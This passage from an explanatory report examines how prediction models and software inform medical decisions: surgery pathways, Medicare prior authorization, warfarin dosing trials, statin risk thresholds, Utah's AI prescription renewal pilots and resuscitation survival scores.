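| Complication index above 20 | 28.0% | 19.1% | 0.63 (0.42–0.92) |
| Any medical complication | 37.3% | 23.7% | 0.53 (0.36–0.76) |

The complication index runs from 0 to 100 and adds up all of a patient's complications, weighted by severity. A single complication that needs a blood transfusion puts a patient just above 20. If the new pathway caused the entire difference of 8.9 percentage points, one fewer patient would score above 20 for every 11 treated.

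That assumption is doubtful because the two groups had their operations at different times, and surgical technique, anaesthesia and staffing can all improve in between. Staff who know they are trying out a new pathway may also take more care with every patient. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences the researchers recorded, such as age and cancer stage, but not for a general improvement in the hospital.

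AIDPRO-CRC, a randomized trial of the approach, addresses this problem by assigning model-guided care at random. Even a clear success would not show how much the model contributed, because the intervention combines a model that sorts patients with additional care for some of them. Better preparation before surgery might help however those patients are selected. To measure the model's contribution, researchers would have to compare it with another way of directing the same resources, such as the surgical team's own judgement, which ranked patients by risk almost as well as SORT did. A success also could not show that AID-SURG should decide who has surgery, because its developers had records only of people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on.

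### When the payer uses the software

A patient can be suitable for an operation and have a surgeon willing to do it, but still not get it because the insurer won't pay. Private insurers in the United States have long required doctors to get approval in advance for many procedures, a practice called prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has mostly paid claims first and reviewed them afterwards.

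The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model changes this for a short list of services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the pilot in June 2025. It started on 1 January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It covers services that the agency considers prone to overuse or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. It excludes emergency care and operations that require a hospital stay.

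Technology companies under contract to CMS use software, including machine learning, to check whether a doctor's request and the supporting records meet Medicare's existing coverage rules, for instance by showing that the patient has already tried other treatments. The software need not predict whether, say, a patient's knee will improve. A doctor can operate without submitting a request, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays.

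The software may support an approval, but CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to make any decision against payment. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with more evidence, and the usual Medicare appeals are available once a claim is denied. These safeguards protect better against a wrong final decision than against delay. A request that succeeds on the third attempt counts as an approval, even if the patient spent weeks in pain waiting for it.

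Critics have focused on the companies' pay, which is a share of the spending their reviews avert, so a company that refuses more requests can earn more. The agency responds that it audits the decisions, adjusts the payments for quality, and has not changed what Medicare covers. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how often reviewers refuse care that the rules allow, which private Medicare plans have sometimes done. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of prior authorization refusals from one week in June 2019 by 15 large insurers, whose reviews also involved clinicians. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reported that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

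## How do models decide who gets a drug, and how much?

For some drugs, the right dose for one person is dangerous for another, and linear regression can estimate the dose a patient needs. Other drugs come in a fairly standard dose, and models are used to identify who should take them. Doctors in Britain and the United States choose patients for statins by comparing each patient's predicted risk with a threshold. A clinician normally writes the prescription, but Utah is testing software that may eventually do this too.

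### A regression that sets a dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots by blocking the enzyme VKORC1, which the body needs to make working clotting factors. Another enzyme, CYP2C9, breaks the drug down. People inherit different versions of the genes for both enzymes, so the dose they need varies widely. Doctors judge the dose by the INR, a blood test result that is higher when blood clots more slowly, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Patients below that range may develop a clot, and those above it may bleed. Doctors traditionally start everybody on much the same dose, often 5 mg a day, and adjust it after each test.

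The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium tried to predict, at the start of treatment, the dose a patient would end up needing. Its paper, *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), fitted a linear regression to the records of 4,043 patients. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) list every coefficient in their supplement to the warfarin guideline of the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC), which advises doctors on using genetic results. The example patient below is a white 70-year-old who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg, and has one less-active copy of each gene.

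| Term | Coefficient | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 5.6044 | 5.6044 |
| Age in decades | −0.2614 | −1.8298 |
| Height in cm | +0.0087 | +1.4790 |
| Weight in kg | +0.0128 | +1.0240 |
| VKORC1 A/G | −0.8677 | −0.8677 |
| VKORC1 A/A | −1.6974 | |
| VKORC1 unknown | −0.4854 | |
| CYP2C9 \*1/\*2 | −0.5211 | |
| CYP2C9 \*1/\*3 | −0.9357 | −0.9357 |
| CYP2C9 \*2/\*2 | −1.0616 | |
| CYP2C9 \*2/\*3 | −1.9206 | |
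| CYP2C9 \*3/\*3 | −2.3312 | |
| CYP2C9 unknown | −0.2188 | |
| Asian | −0.1092 | |
| Black or African American | −0.2760 | |
| Race missing or mixed | −0.1032 | |
| Takes a drug that speeds up warfarin's breakdown | +1.1816 | |
| Takes amiodarone (a heart rhythm drug) | −0.5503 | |
| Sum | | 4.4742 |

The sum is the square root of the weekly dose, so this patient's dose is 20.0 mg a week, or 2.9 mg a day. With the common version of both genes, the same patient's sum would be 6.2776 and the dose 5.6 mg a day, almost twice as much. Because the sum is squared, a given coefficient changes a large dose by more milligrams than a small one. Amiodarone, for example, would lower the 2.9 mg dose by about 0.7 mg a day and the 5.6 mg dose by about 0.9 mg.

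The consortium tested the formula on another 1,009 patients and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 20% of the patient's eventual stable dose. Among patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, the formula was accurate for 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for a version without genetic information. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. So the genetic information helped most for patients whose needs were furthest from a standard dose, though the formula was still off by more than 20% for three-quarters of the high-dose patients.

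### Three trials of genetic dosing

A more accurate starting dose should keep a patient's INR in range more of the time. Three large randomized trials tested whether genetic dosing does this or prevents harm, and their results conflicted.

Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) reported the American COAG trial in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*. They randomly assigned 1,015 patients at 18 centres to have their dose set by one of two sets of formulas for the first five days of treatment. Both sets used clinical facts such as age and body size, but only one also used the patients' genes. Its formulas differed from the consortium's but relied on the same two genes. Neither patients nor their doctors knew the dose for four weeks.

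Patients whose dose took account of their genes had an INR in the target range 45.2% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the others. The genetic formula didn't improve control of the INR, even though it predicted maintenance doses about as well as the researchers expected, with an average error of 1.3 mg a day at the start of treatment.

Black patients did worse with the genetic formulas. Those given genetic dosing spent 35.2% of the time in range, compared with 43.5% for those dosed on clinical facts alone, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.0). They were also more likely to have an INR above the range. Among the other patients, genetic dosing did slightly better (48.8% against 46.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison by race involved only 255 Black patients, but the researchers had planned it in advance and expected a difference.

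The likely explanation is the choice of gene variants. COAG tested for the \*2 and \*3 variants of CYP2C9. Others that slow the drug's breakdown (\*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11) occur mostly in people of African ancestry. African Americans who carry a nearby variant, rs12777823, also tend to need a lower dose, whether or not they have \*2 or \*3. The review *Cardiovascular precision medicine* cites these omissions as a reason such formulas work less well for patients of African ancestry. A formula that includes only \*2 and \*3 gives a patient with \*8 the dose for someone who breaks warfarin down normally, which is too high. The high INRs in COAG fit this explanation. Adding a term for race, as COAG's formulas did, can't correct the error, because it changes every Black patient's dose by the same proportion whether or not the patient has one of these variants.

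Genetic dosing did better in EU-PACT, a European trial. According to *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress*, the trial's 455 patients had either atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, or a clot in a vein. Over 12 weeks, patients on genetic dosing were in the therapeutic INR range 67.4% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the control group, and they reached that range in 21 days instead of 29.

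The EU-PACT trial built on the consortium's formula by giving larger doses for the first three days, because warfarin takes time to build up. The size of the increase depended on how quickly the patient's version of CYP2C9 clears the drug. Under Johnson and colleagues' rule, the 70-year-old above would take 5.6 mg on the first day, 4.7 mg on the second and 3.8 mg on the third, then 2.9 mg a day after that. The control group got a fixed loading regimen that wasn't adjusted for age, size or genes. Because the other group's dose was adjusted for all three, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the genes.

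GIFT, the largest of the trials, avoided that problem by comparing genetic dosing with a clinical formula, as COAG had. Its patients were having a hip or knee replaced. The researchers counted patients who had major bleeding, had an INR of 4 or more, developed a clot in a vein, or died. The review *Warfarin* reports that, among 1,650 randomized patients, 10.8% of the genetic group and 14.7% of the clinical group had at least one of these outcomes. That is one fewer patient for every 26 dosed by genotype. Most of the difference came from high INR readings, which indicate a risk of bleeding but are not injuries.

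| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Result with genetic dosing | Result in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAG | 1,015, of whom 27% were Black | Clinical formula | 45.2% of time in range | 45.4% |
| EU-PACT | 455 | Fixed loading dose | 67.4% of time in range | 60.3% |
| GIFT | 1,650, of whom about 6% were Black | Clinical formula | 10.8% had an event | 14.7% |

The GIFT and COAG trials conflict less than their overall results suggest. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* points out that genetic dosing raised time in therapeutic range by 3.4 percentage points in GIFT, close to the 2.8-point gain among COAG's non-Black patients. Both trials' results would make sense if genetic dosing slightly helps patients whose variants the formula includes and harms some of those whose variants it leaves out.

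Some of the benefit may carry over to ordinary practice. *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* compared 119 patients at three British clinics that tested genes on the spot with 93 at three matched clinics that dosed as usual. Time in range was 62.7% with testing and 55.3% without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics may have differed in other ways.

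Professional bodies still disagree about whether to use genetic tests to set warfarin doses. CPIC's 2017 guideline recommends using a patient's genetic results if they are available, but advises doctors to ignore them for patients of African ancestry if the laboratory did not test for the additional variants. Cardiology and thoracic societies don't recommend testing people before they start warfarin, according to the review *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*. The decision affects fewer patients than it did in 2009, because newer anticoagulants such as apixaban, which need no INR monitoring, have replaced warfarin for many people, though not for those with mechanical heart valves.

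### Statins and the 10% threshold

With statins the main decision is whether to treat at all. These drugs lower cholesterol and reduce the chance of a heart attack or stroke, and most people who take them have never had either. British general practitioners (GPs) estimate that chance with QRISK3, a set of Cox regressions that Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle published in 2017. They fitted it to the records of 7.9 million patients in England. Besides age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, it uses conditions such as kidney disease, migraine and severe mental illness, and the result is a percentage risk over ten years. (The developers did not adjust for statins that patients began during follow-up.)

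The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises doctors to offer 20 mg of atorvastatin a day to people whose QRISK3 score is 10% or more. In its 2023 guideline, NICE also advises against ruling out a statin for people who score below 10% if they are informed and want one, or if the score may underestimate their risk. Doctors can consider treatment without calculating a score for people with type 1 diabetes, chronic kidney disease or inherited high cholesterol, because these conditions already put them at high enough risk.

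NICE halved the threshold from 20% to 10% in 2014, after the price of statins had dropped and evidence had accumulated that they help people at lower risk. In the threshold formula, the harm and cost of treating someone unnecessarily had fallen relative to the benefit. NICE estimated that up to 4.5 million more people became eligible. Ueda, Lung and colleagues (2017), in *Application of the 2014 NICE cholesterol guidelines in the English population*, calculated that 11.8 million adults aged 30 to 84, or 37%, qualified for a statin without having had cardiovascular disease. They included almost all men over 60 and all women over 75. At those ages the equation barely affects who is eligible, because age alone puts nearly everyone over the threshold.

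In the United States, the main change has been to the equations used to estimate cardiovascular risk. From 2013, American guidelines used the Pooled Cohort Equations, and doctors generally discussed a statin when a patient's ten-year risk reached 7.5%. These equations came from older studies and overestimated risk for many present-day patients. The American Heart Association later commissioned the PREVENT equations, which Khan, Matsushita and colleagues developed and tested on the records of more than six million adults. Unlike the earlier equations, PREVENT includes kidney function and leaves out race.

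Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) applied both sets of equations to a national health survey. The average predicted risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. If doctors had kept the same threshold, the change in equations alone would have reduced the number of people eligible for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 4 million of those who would have lost eligibility were already taking one.

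PREVENT is better calibrated than the earlier equations, but people who fall below the treatment threshold under it should not necessarily stop treatment. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that using PREVENT with the old thresholds for both statins and blood pressure drugs could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, because people at modest risk still benefit from treatment. People with a 7.5% risk by the earlier equations had, on average, a risk of about 4% by PREVENT, so the old threshold was in effect lower than it looked.

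The 2026 cholesterol guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted the PREVENT risk equation and lowered the risk thresholds. Borderline risk now starts at 3%, intermediate at 5% and high at 10%. The guideline generally recommends a statin from 5% and advises discussing one between 3% and 5%. A PREVENT score of 6% is therefore above the new threshold for a statin, though it would have been below the old one. To interpret a score, a doctor needs to know which equation produced it and which guideline applies.

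### The 2016 QRISK2 fault

When treatment depends on a threshold, a programming error can move people across it in both directions. In May 2016 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the British regulator of medical devices, announced that the SystmOne records system had been miscalculating some patients' scores on QRISK2, the version then in use. About 2,500 GP practices used SystmOne. The published equation was sound, but the software company, TPP, had programmed it incorrectly, and the error dated back to 2009.

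Up to 300,000 patients might have received a wrong score, according to press reports. Patients whose scores were too high may have taken a statin they would otherwise have declined, and doctors may have told patients whose scores were too low that they didn't need one. The regulator described the risk to patients as low. TPP corrected the calculator and gave practices lists of affected patients so that GPs could recalculate their scores and call in anyone whose treatment might need to change.

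An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the fault. If a patient with a score of 8% has a heart attack, the score could still be right, because 8 in every 100 such patients are expected to have one. Recalculating a sample of scores with the original equation would have exposed the fault without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

### Risk estimates that changed prescribing

The INSPIRE trials tested a risk estimate that appears while a doctor is choosing an antibiotic. Doctors often give hospital patients an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which also kills resistant bacteria, before the laboratory has identified the infection. Most patients don't need it, and heavy use encourages resistance. The software estimated each patient's risk of infection with resistant bacteria. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient whose risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended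 a standard one instead, but the doctor could override it.

Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59 American community hospitals to use the prompts, along with staff education and feedback, or to continue their usual programme for careful antibiotic use. The trials covered the first three days of treatment outside intensive care.

| Infection | Patients | Fall in extended-spectrum treatment (95% interval) |
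|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28% (22% to 34%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 127,403 | 17% (11% to 23%) |

The obvious danger was undertreating someone who did have a resistant infection, but length of stay and transfers to intensive care were similar in the two groups of hospitals. Two later trials in 92 hospitals found falls of 28% for skin and soft tissue infections and 35% for abdominal infections. The trials show that a fairly simple prediction, delivered before the doctor signs the order, can change many prescriptions without evident harm. However, the hospitals received the prompts, education and feedback as a package, so the trials don't show how much the risk estimate achieved alone.

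The US Department of Veterans Affairs used a regression model, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), to estimate the chance that a patient already taking opioids would have an overdose or a suicide-related event. The department required its hospitals to have a team with several kinds of expertise review the care of the highest-scoring patients. Reviewers could suggest a lower dose, mental health care or a supply of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.

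Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023) evaluated the policy at 140 facilities. The department randomly chose when each facility had to extend its reviews from the top 1% of risk scores to the top 5%, so researchers could compare patients who were subject to the requirement with similar patients who were not yet subject to it. Among 44,042 patients, the odds of dying from any cause within about four months were 22% lower under the requirement (odds ratio 0.78, 95% interval 0.65 to 0.94).

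This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of a threshold, because the trial changed the threshold and then counted deaths. It is weaker evidence about prescribing, because the deaths avoided might have resulted more from the conversations and referrals that followed a review than from any change in opioid dose. A health system that used the same score to cut off high-risk patients' opioids could not expect the same result, and might harm them, since stopping opioids abruptly is dangerous.

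### Software that renews prescriptions

Doctors in the INSPIRE trials could ignore the prompt, and the veterans' teams could decide that no change was needed. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot intended to remove doctors from many routine prescription renewals. Doctronic, the company running it, uses a generative AI chatbot, which is far more complex than the regressions above.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity online and answers questions about their medicines and medical history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for the company. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90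 days and cover about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and contraceptives. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and the company excluded injectable drugs as a precaution.

State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a Utah programme can temporarily relax such rules for companies testing AI. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and requires monthly reports on how many requests the software accepts and refuses, how often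 physicians agree with it, and any harm the company learns of.

Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah has three planned phases. In the first, a physician must authorize every renewal. In the second, the company reviews 10% of cases, and in the third it checks random samples. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The software was assessing each request but had not yet prescribed on its own.

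In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a physician, according to results the state released.

| Software's decision | Share of requests | First physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% agreed; 9% wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% agreed; 31% thought it overly cautious |

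A second physician then reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had not approved. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved, some of which the second might have questioned. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical licensing board, has a more useful comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

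Agreement is also a limited test of safety, because the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the software had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, its recommendation could look reasonable to everyone who read the file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the software should have to consult the patient's existing health record, which might reveal such gaps. According to the slides, changes to the pilot include better access to records, an outside check of the company's data, and the removal of one drug from the list.

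After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office also acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

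Renewal software could help people who run out of blood pressure tablets or antidepressants because they can't get an appointment. Some become ill as a result. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. To find out whether the software helps, researchers would need to compare its users with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions.

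In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answers the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the later ones, when most patients will get a renewal that no physician has seen. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

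Other pilots have started before Doctronic's has finished. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies had pilots by October and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. One of the companies, Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's software to match physicians' decisions in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early figures would fail that standard with or without the second physician. A human physician would fail it too if physicians reviewing renewals agree with each other only about nine times in ten.

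The newest pilot goes beyond renewals to first prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its software to prescribe acne treatment after a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a monthly sample of 10% of cases, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

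To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Acne is a sensible place to start because the treatments are well understood and mistakes are seldom dangerous. But a few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be far too high for a mild skin condition. The software won't have had enough users to reveal such harm until the third stage, when physicians see only a tenth of routine prescriptions.

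## Can a model tell when resuscitation should not be tried?

A decision not to attempt resuscitation takes effect when the patient's heart stops, and by then there is almost no time to reconsider it. Doctors would therefore like to know in advance how likely resuscitation is to work, and researchers have built scores to estimate this.

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines chest compressions, electric shocks, ventilation and drugs. Doctors began using it in the 1960s for people whose hearts had stopped suddenly, usually after a heart attack, and who could otherwise expect to recover. Most hospitals now attempt it on anyone whose heart stops unless the records contain a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which British hospitals call a DNACPR decision. According to Law & Religion UK's *Do Not Resuscitate* (2014), English judges heard evidence in 2014 that 68% of people die in hospital and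 that 80% of these have an order in place, which amounts to more than half of all deaths.

### What an order covers, and the grounds for one

A DNR order applies only to CPR. Under the main British guidance, *Decisions relating to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (British Medical Association, Resuscitation Council (UK) and Royal College of Nursing, 2016), a patient with an order should still get any other treatment that would help, such as antibiotics or intensive care. Some staff nevertheless treat an order as a reason to withhold other treatment. Staff may attempt CPR despite an order if the heart stops for a reversible reason that nobody had in mind when writing it, such as choking or a blocked breathing tube. The guidance is under review, according to the accompanying Resuscitation Council UK web page of the same title.

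A senior doctor normally makes the order. In the High Court judgment *Tracey v Cambridge NHS Trust*, Davies (2012) quotes the policy of Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, which gave the decision to the consultant in charge. A less senior doctor could make a provisional order, which lapsed unless the consultant signed it within 72 hours. Relatives could give their views but not decide, unless the patient had given one of them legal power to do so.

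The Cambridge policy and the national guidance set out three kinds of reason for a do-not-resuscitate order, and a survival score is relevant to each in a different way.

| Ground | What the doctor needs to know | The patient's part in the decision | What a survival score can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR would fail | Whether it could restart the heart and breathing for a sustained period | The doctor must normally explain the decision but does not need consent | An estimate of the chance of success |
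| The patient would survive in a state they would not accept | The patient's likely condition afterwards, and what the patient values | The patient takes part; if the patient lacks capacity, the team consults those close to them and decides in the patient's best interests | Part of the answer |
| The patient refuses CPR | Whether the refusal is valid and applies to the situation | The refusal is binding | Nothing |

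A patient with capacity can refuse CPR with a 60% chance of recovery as freely as with a 1% chance. When the concern is the patient's condition afterwards, a score might estimate the chance of severe brain damage, but whether life with that damage would be acceptable depends on the patient. (Some researchers are trying to predict this too, for patients who can no longer say.)

### When doctors must tell the patient

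Janet Tracey, a care home manager with terminal lung cancer, broke her neck in a road accident in February 2011. Doctors at Addenbrooke's put her on a ventilator and twice failed to wean her off it. On 27 February they placed a DNR order in her notes. She then came off the ventilator, her family objected to the order, and the doctors cancelled it after three days. Her condition worsened again, the doctors wrote a second order, and she died on 7 March.

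In June 2014 the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had breached her right to respect for private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, by not involving her in the first decision. A barristers' summary, 39 Essex Chambers' *R (Tracey) v Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust & Ors* (2014), sets out the resulting duty. Doctors need convincing reasons not to involve a patient. Likely physical or psychological harm is enough, but distress alone is not. Doctors who believe that CPR would be futile must still tell the patient, who can then seek a second opinion. The doctors don't have to arrange one if the whole team agrees that CPR would be futile.

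The court left the medical judgement with the doctors and refused to order the government to issue a single national policy. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Do Not Resuscitate notices* (2014), the Resuscitation Council, which intervened in the case, had feared that a duty to consult would lead doctors to go back to attempting CPR on patients who could not benefit from it.

In Texas, a doctor who considers a treatment futile may withdraw it after consulting an ethics committee, as Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. The American Medical Association recommends a longer process for disputes, in which doctors first try to reach agreement in five steps. If they fail, they refer the case to an ethics committee, then try to transfer the patient to another institution, and stop treatment only as a last resort. Critics of the committee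 system object that it moves the decision from one group of doctors to another, with no outside review and no stated criteria.

The English duty applies before a doctor writes the order, whether or not anyone disagrees. The Texan procedure concerns the withdrawal of treatment and relies on a committee. A score could inform the discussion in either place, but a doctor in England who wrote an order because of a low score without telling the patient would normally be repeating the Cambridge hospital's mistake.

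### Two scores for survival with good brain function

The 2013 Good Outcome Following Attempted Resuscitation (GO-FAR) score, based on an American registry, uses 13 patient characteristics to predict who will leave hospital with excellent brain function after an in-hospital cardiac arrest. A 2020 revision, GO-FAR 2, predicts a slightly broader outcome. When Swedish researchers tested the original score in 2018, its predicted chances didn't match their patients' outcomes, so they used Stockholm data to build their own nine-variable score, Prediction of Outcome for In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest (PIHCA).

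Both scores use only facts doctors can know before the heart stops. PIHCA includes whether the patient was alert on admission and whether they have sepsis, pneumonia, low blood pressure, breathing failure or an acute kidney injury. It also includes long-term illnesses. GO-FAR 2 uses several of the same factors, plus cancer that has spread and poor liver function. Each score weights its factors and adds them up, much as SORT does for surgery.

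The outcome is survival to discharge in category 1 or 2 of the Cerebral Performance Category scale. Category 1 means good brain function, and category 2 means moderate disability with enough function to live independently. Survivors with severe disability count as failures, along with patients who die. This grouping involves a judgement about which lives are worth trying to save. Many people would agree with it, but some patients would not.

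Karim, Piscator and colleagues (2026) compared the scores in *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest*. They collected data on 647 cardiac arrests at three Swedish hospitals between 2015 and 2021, all in adults who received resuscitation. In the 501 cases with complete records, 28% of patients survived with good brain function.

| | PIHCA | GO-FAR 2 |
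|---|---|---|
| Result it gives | A percentage | One of four bands, from "very poor" (0–5%) to "above average" (over 30%) |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.51–0.88) | 1.02 (0.73–1.34) |
| Where predictions were off | Too low between about 3% and 12% | Too high between about 40% and 70% |

The difference in AUC could be due to chance. PIHCA ranked patients less well here than in its original study, where its AUC was 0.81. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with low chances put too low and high chances too high, which often happens when a model has fitted the noise in its original data. GO-FAR 2 had a better slope, but its developers had not published the intercept, which is needed to turn the weighted sum into a reliable percentage, and did not respond to requests for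 it.

PIHCA's errors matter more than you would expect from their size, because doctors mostly consider DNR orders for patients with a low chance of survival. Karim and colleagues tested what would happen if hospitals used a fixed cut-off.

| PIHCA cut-off | Patients below it | Survived with good brain function | Share of all poor outcomes below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0 | Under 1% |
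| 3% | 33 | 4 (12%) | 8% |
| 5% | 57 | 6 (11%) | 14% |
| 10% | 134 | 15 (11%) | 32% |
| 15% | 195 | 27 (14%) | 45% |

Researchers have previously suggested cut-offs of 1% and 3%. By the threshold formula, withholding CPR below 3% treats one good survival as worth about 32 failed attempts. If the predictions were right, at most one of the 33 patients below that cut-off would be expected to survive with good brain function, but four did. Following the rule would have let those four die, and CPR would still have been attempted on 92% of the patients who went on to have a poor outcome. With only 33 patients, the true survival rate is uncertain, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 28%, so even its lower end is about the same as the cut-off.

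Karim and colleagues conclude that no cut-off worked well enough and argue against using one. They still think either score could inform a discussion, and they prefer PIHCA, which two of them developed, because its inputs are easier to find at the bedside. Doctors' own predictions are a weak alternative. In earlier studies, their predictions of survival after CPR were sometimes no better than chance, and doctors given the same case summaries gave very different estimates. A score with an AUC of 0.73 could improve on that, although the Swedish study did not compare the score with doctors' predictions.

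### The patients missing from the data

The Swedish register includes a cardiac arrest only if somebody started chest compressions or gave a shock. Patients with DNR orders therefore rarely appear in it, and the researchers excluded the 15 who did. As a result, a score meant to help doctors decide who should have a DNR order has no data on the patients most like those being considered for one.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have the same score, but 60 of them are frail, which the score doesn't measure. CPR would save 2% of the frail patients and 10% of the others. Doctors can see the frailty, so they write DNR orders for all 60. The register then contains only the other 40, and a model fitted to it gives everyone with that score a 10% chance of survival. The true average for all 100 is about 5%, and for a frail patient the estimate is five times too high.

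Resuscitation teams can also distort the data in the other direction. They stop when they think continuing is pointless, and in Sweden they decide this case by case. If they give up sooner on patients who look unlikely to survive, some who might have lived will die, and the model will learn that such patients don't survive. Registry data can't show which distortion is larger. To find out, doctors would have to attempt CPR on people who had refused it or whom they expected it to harm.

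The missing patients may also help explain why PIHCA underestimated survival. The model was fitted to data from 2013 and 2014. If Swedish doctors have since written more DNR orders, the patients who still receive CPR are healthier than those in the data, and the model will underestimate their survival. Karim and colleagues offer this as one explanation, alongside better monitoring and care. A change in DNR practice can therefore make a score less accurate even if CPR works as well as before.

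### What clinicians do with a prediction

SUPPORT, an American trial reported in 1995, was the first large test of whether forecasts change care near the end of life. It involved 4,804 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely result of CPR and future disability. Specially trained nurses also talked to patients and families about their wishes and passed these on. Compared with the control group, communication was no better, DNR orders were no more frequent and came no earlier, and patients spent as many days in intensive care before death. This surprised many people who had assumed that doctors mainly lacked information.

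Recent trials have combined predictions with prompts to act on them. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports one such trial, which covered 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania. A machine learning model estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days, and a chance of 10% or more counted as high risk. Each week, clinicians received a list of high-risk patients with upcoming appointments and an email comparing how often they and their colleagues discussed patients' goals. They also received a text message on the morning of each high-risk patient's appointment. The clinics started using these prompts at different times, in random order.

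| Outcome | Before | With the prompts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, high-risk appointments | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84–3.72) |
| Conversation recorded, other appointments | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 (1.52–2.82) |
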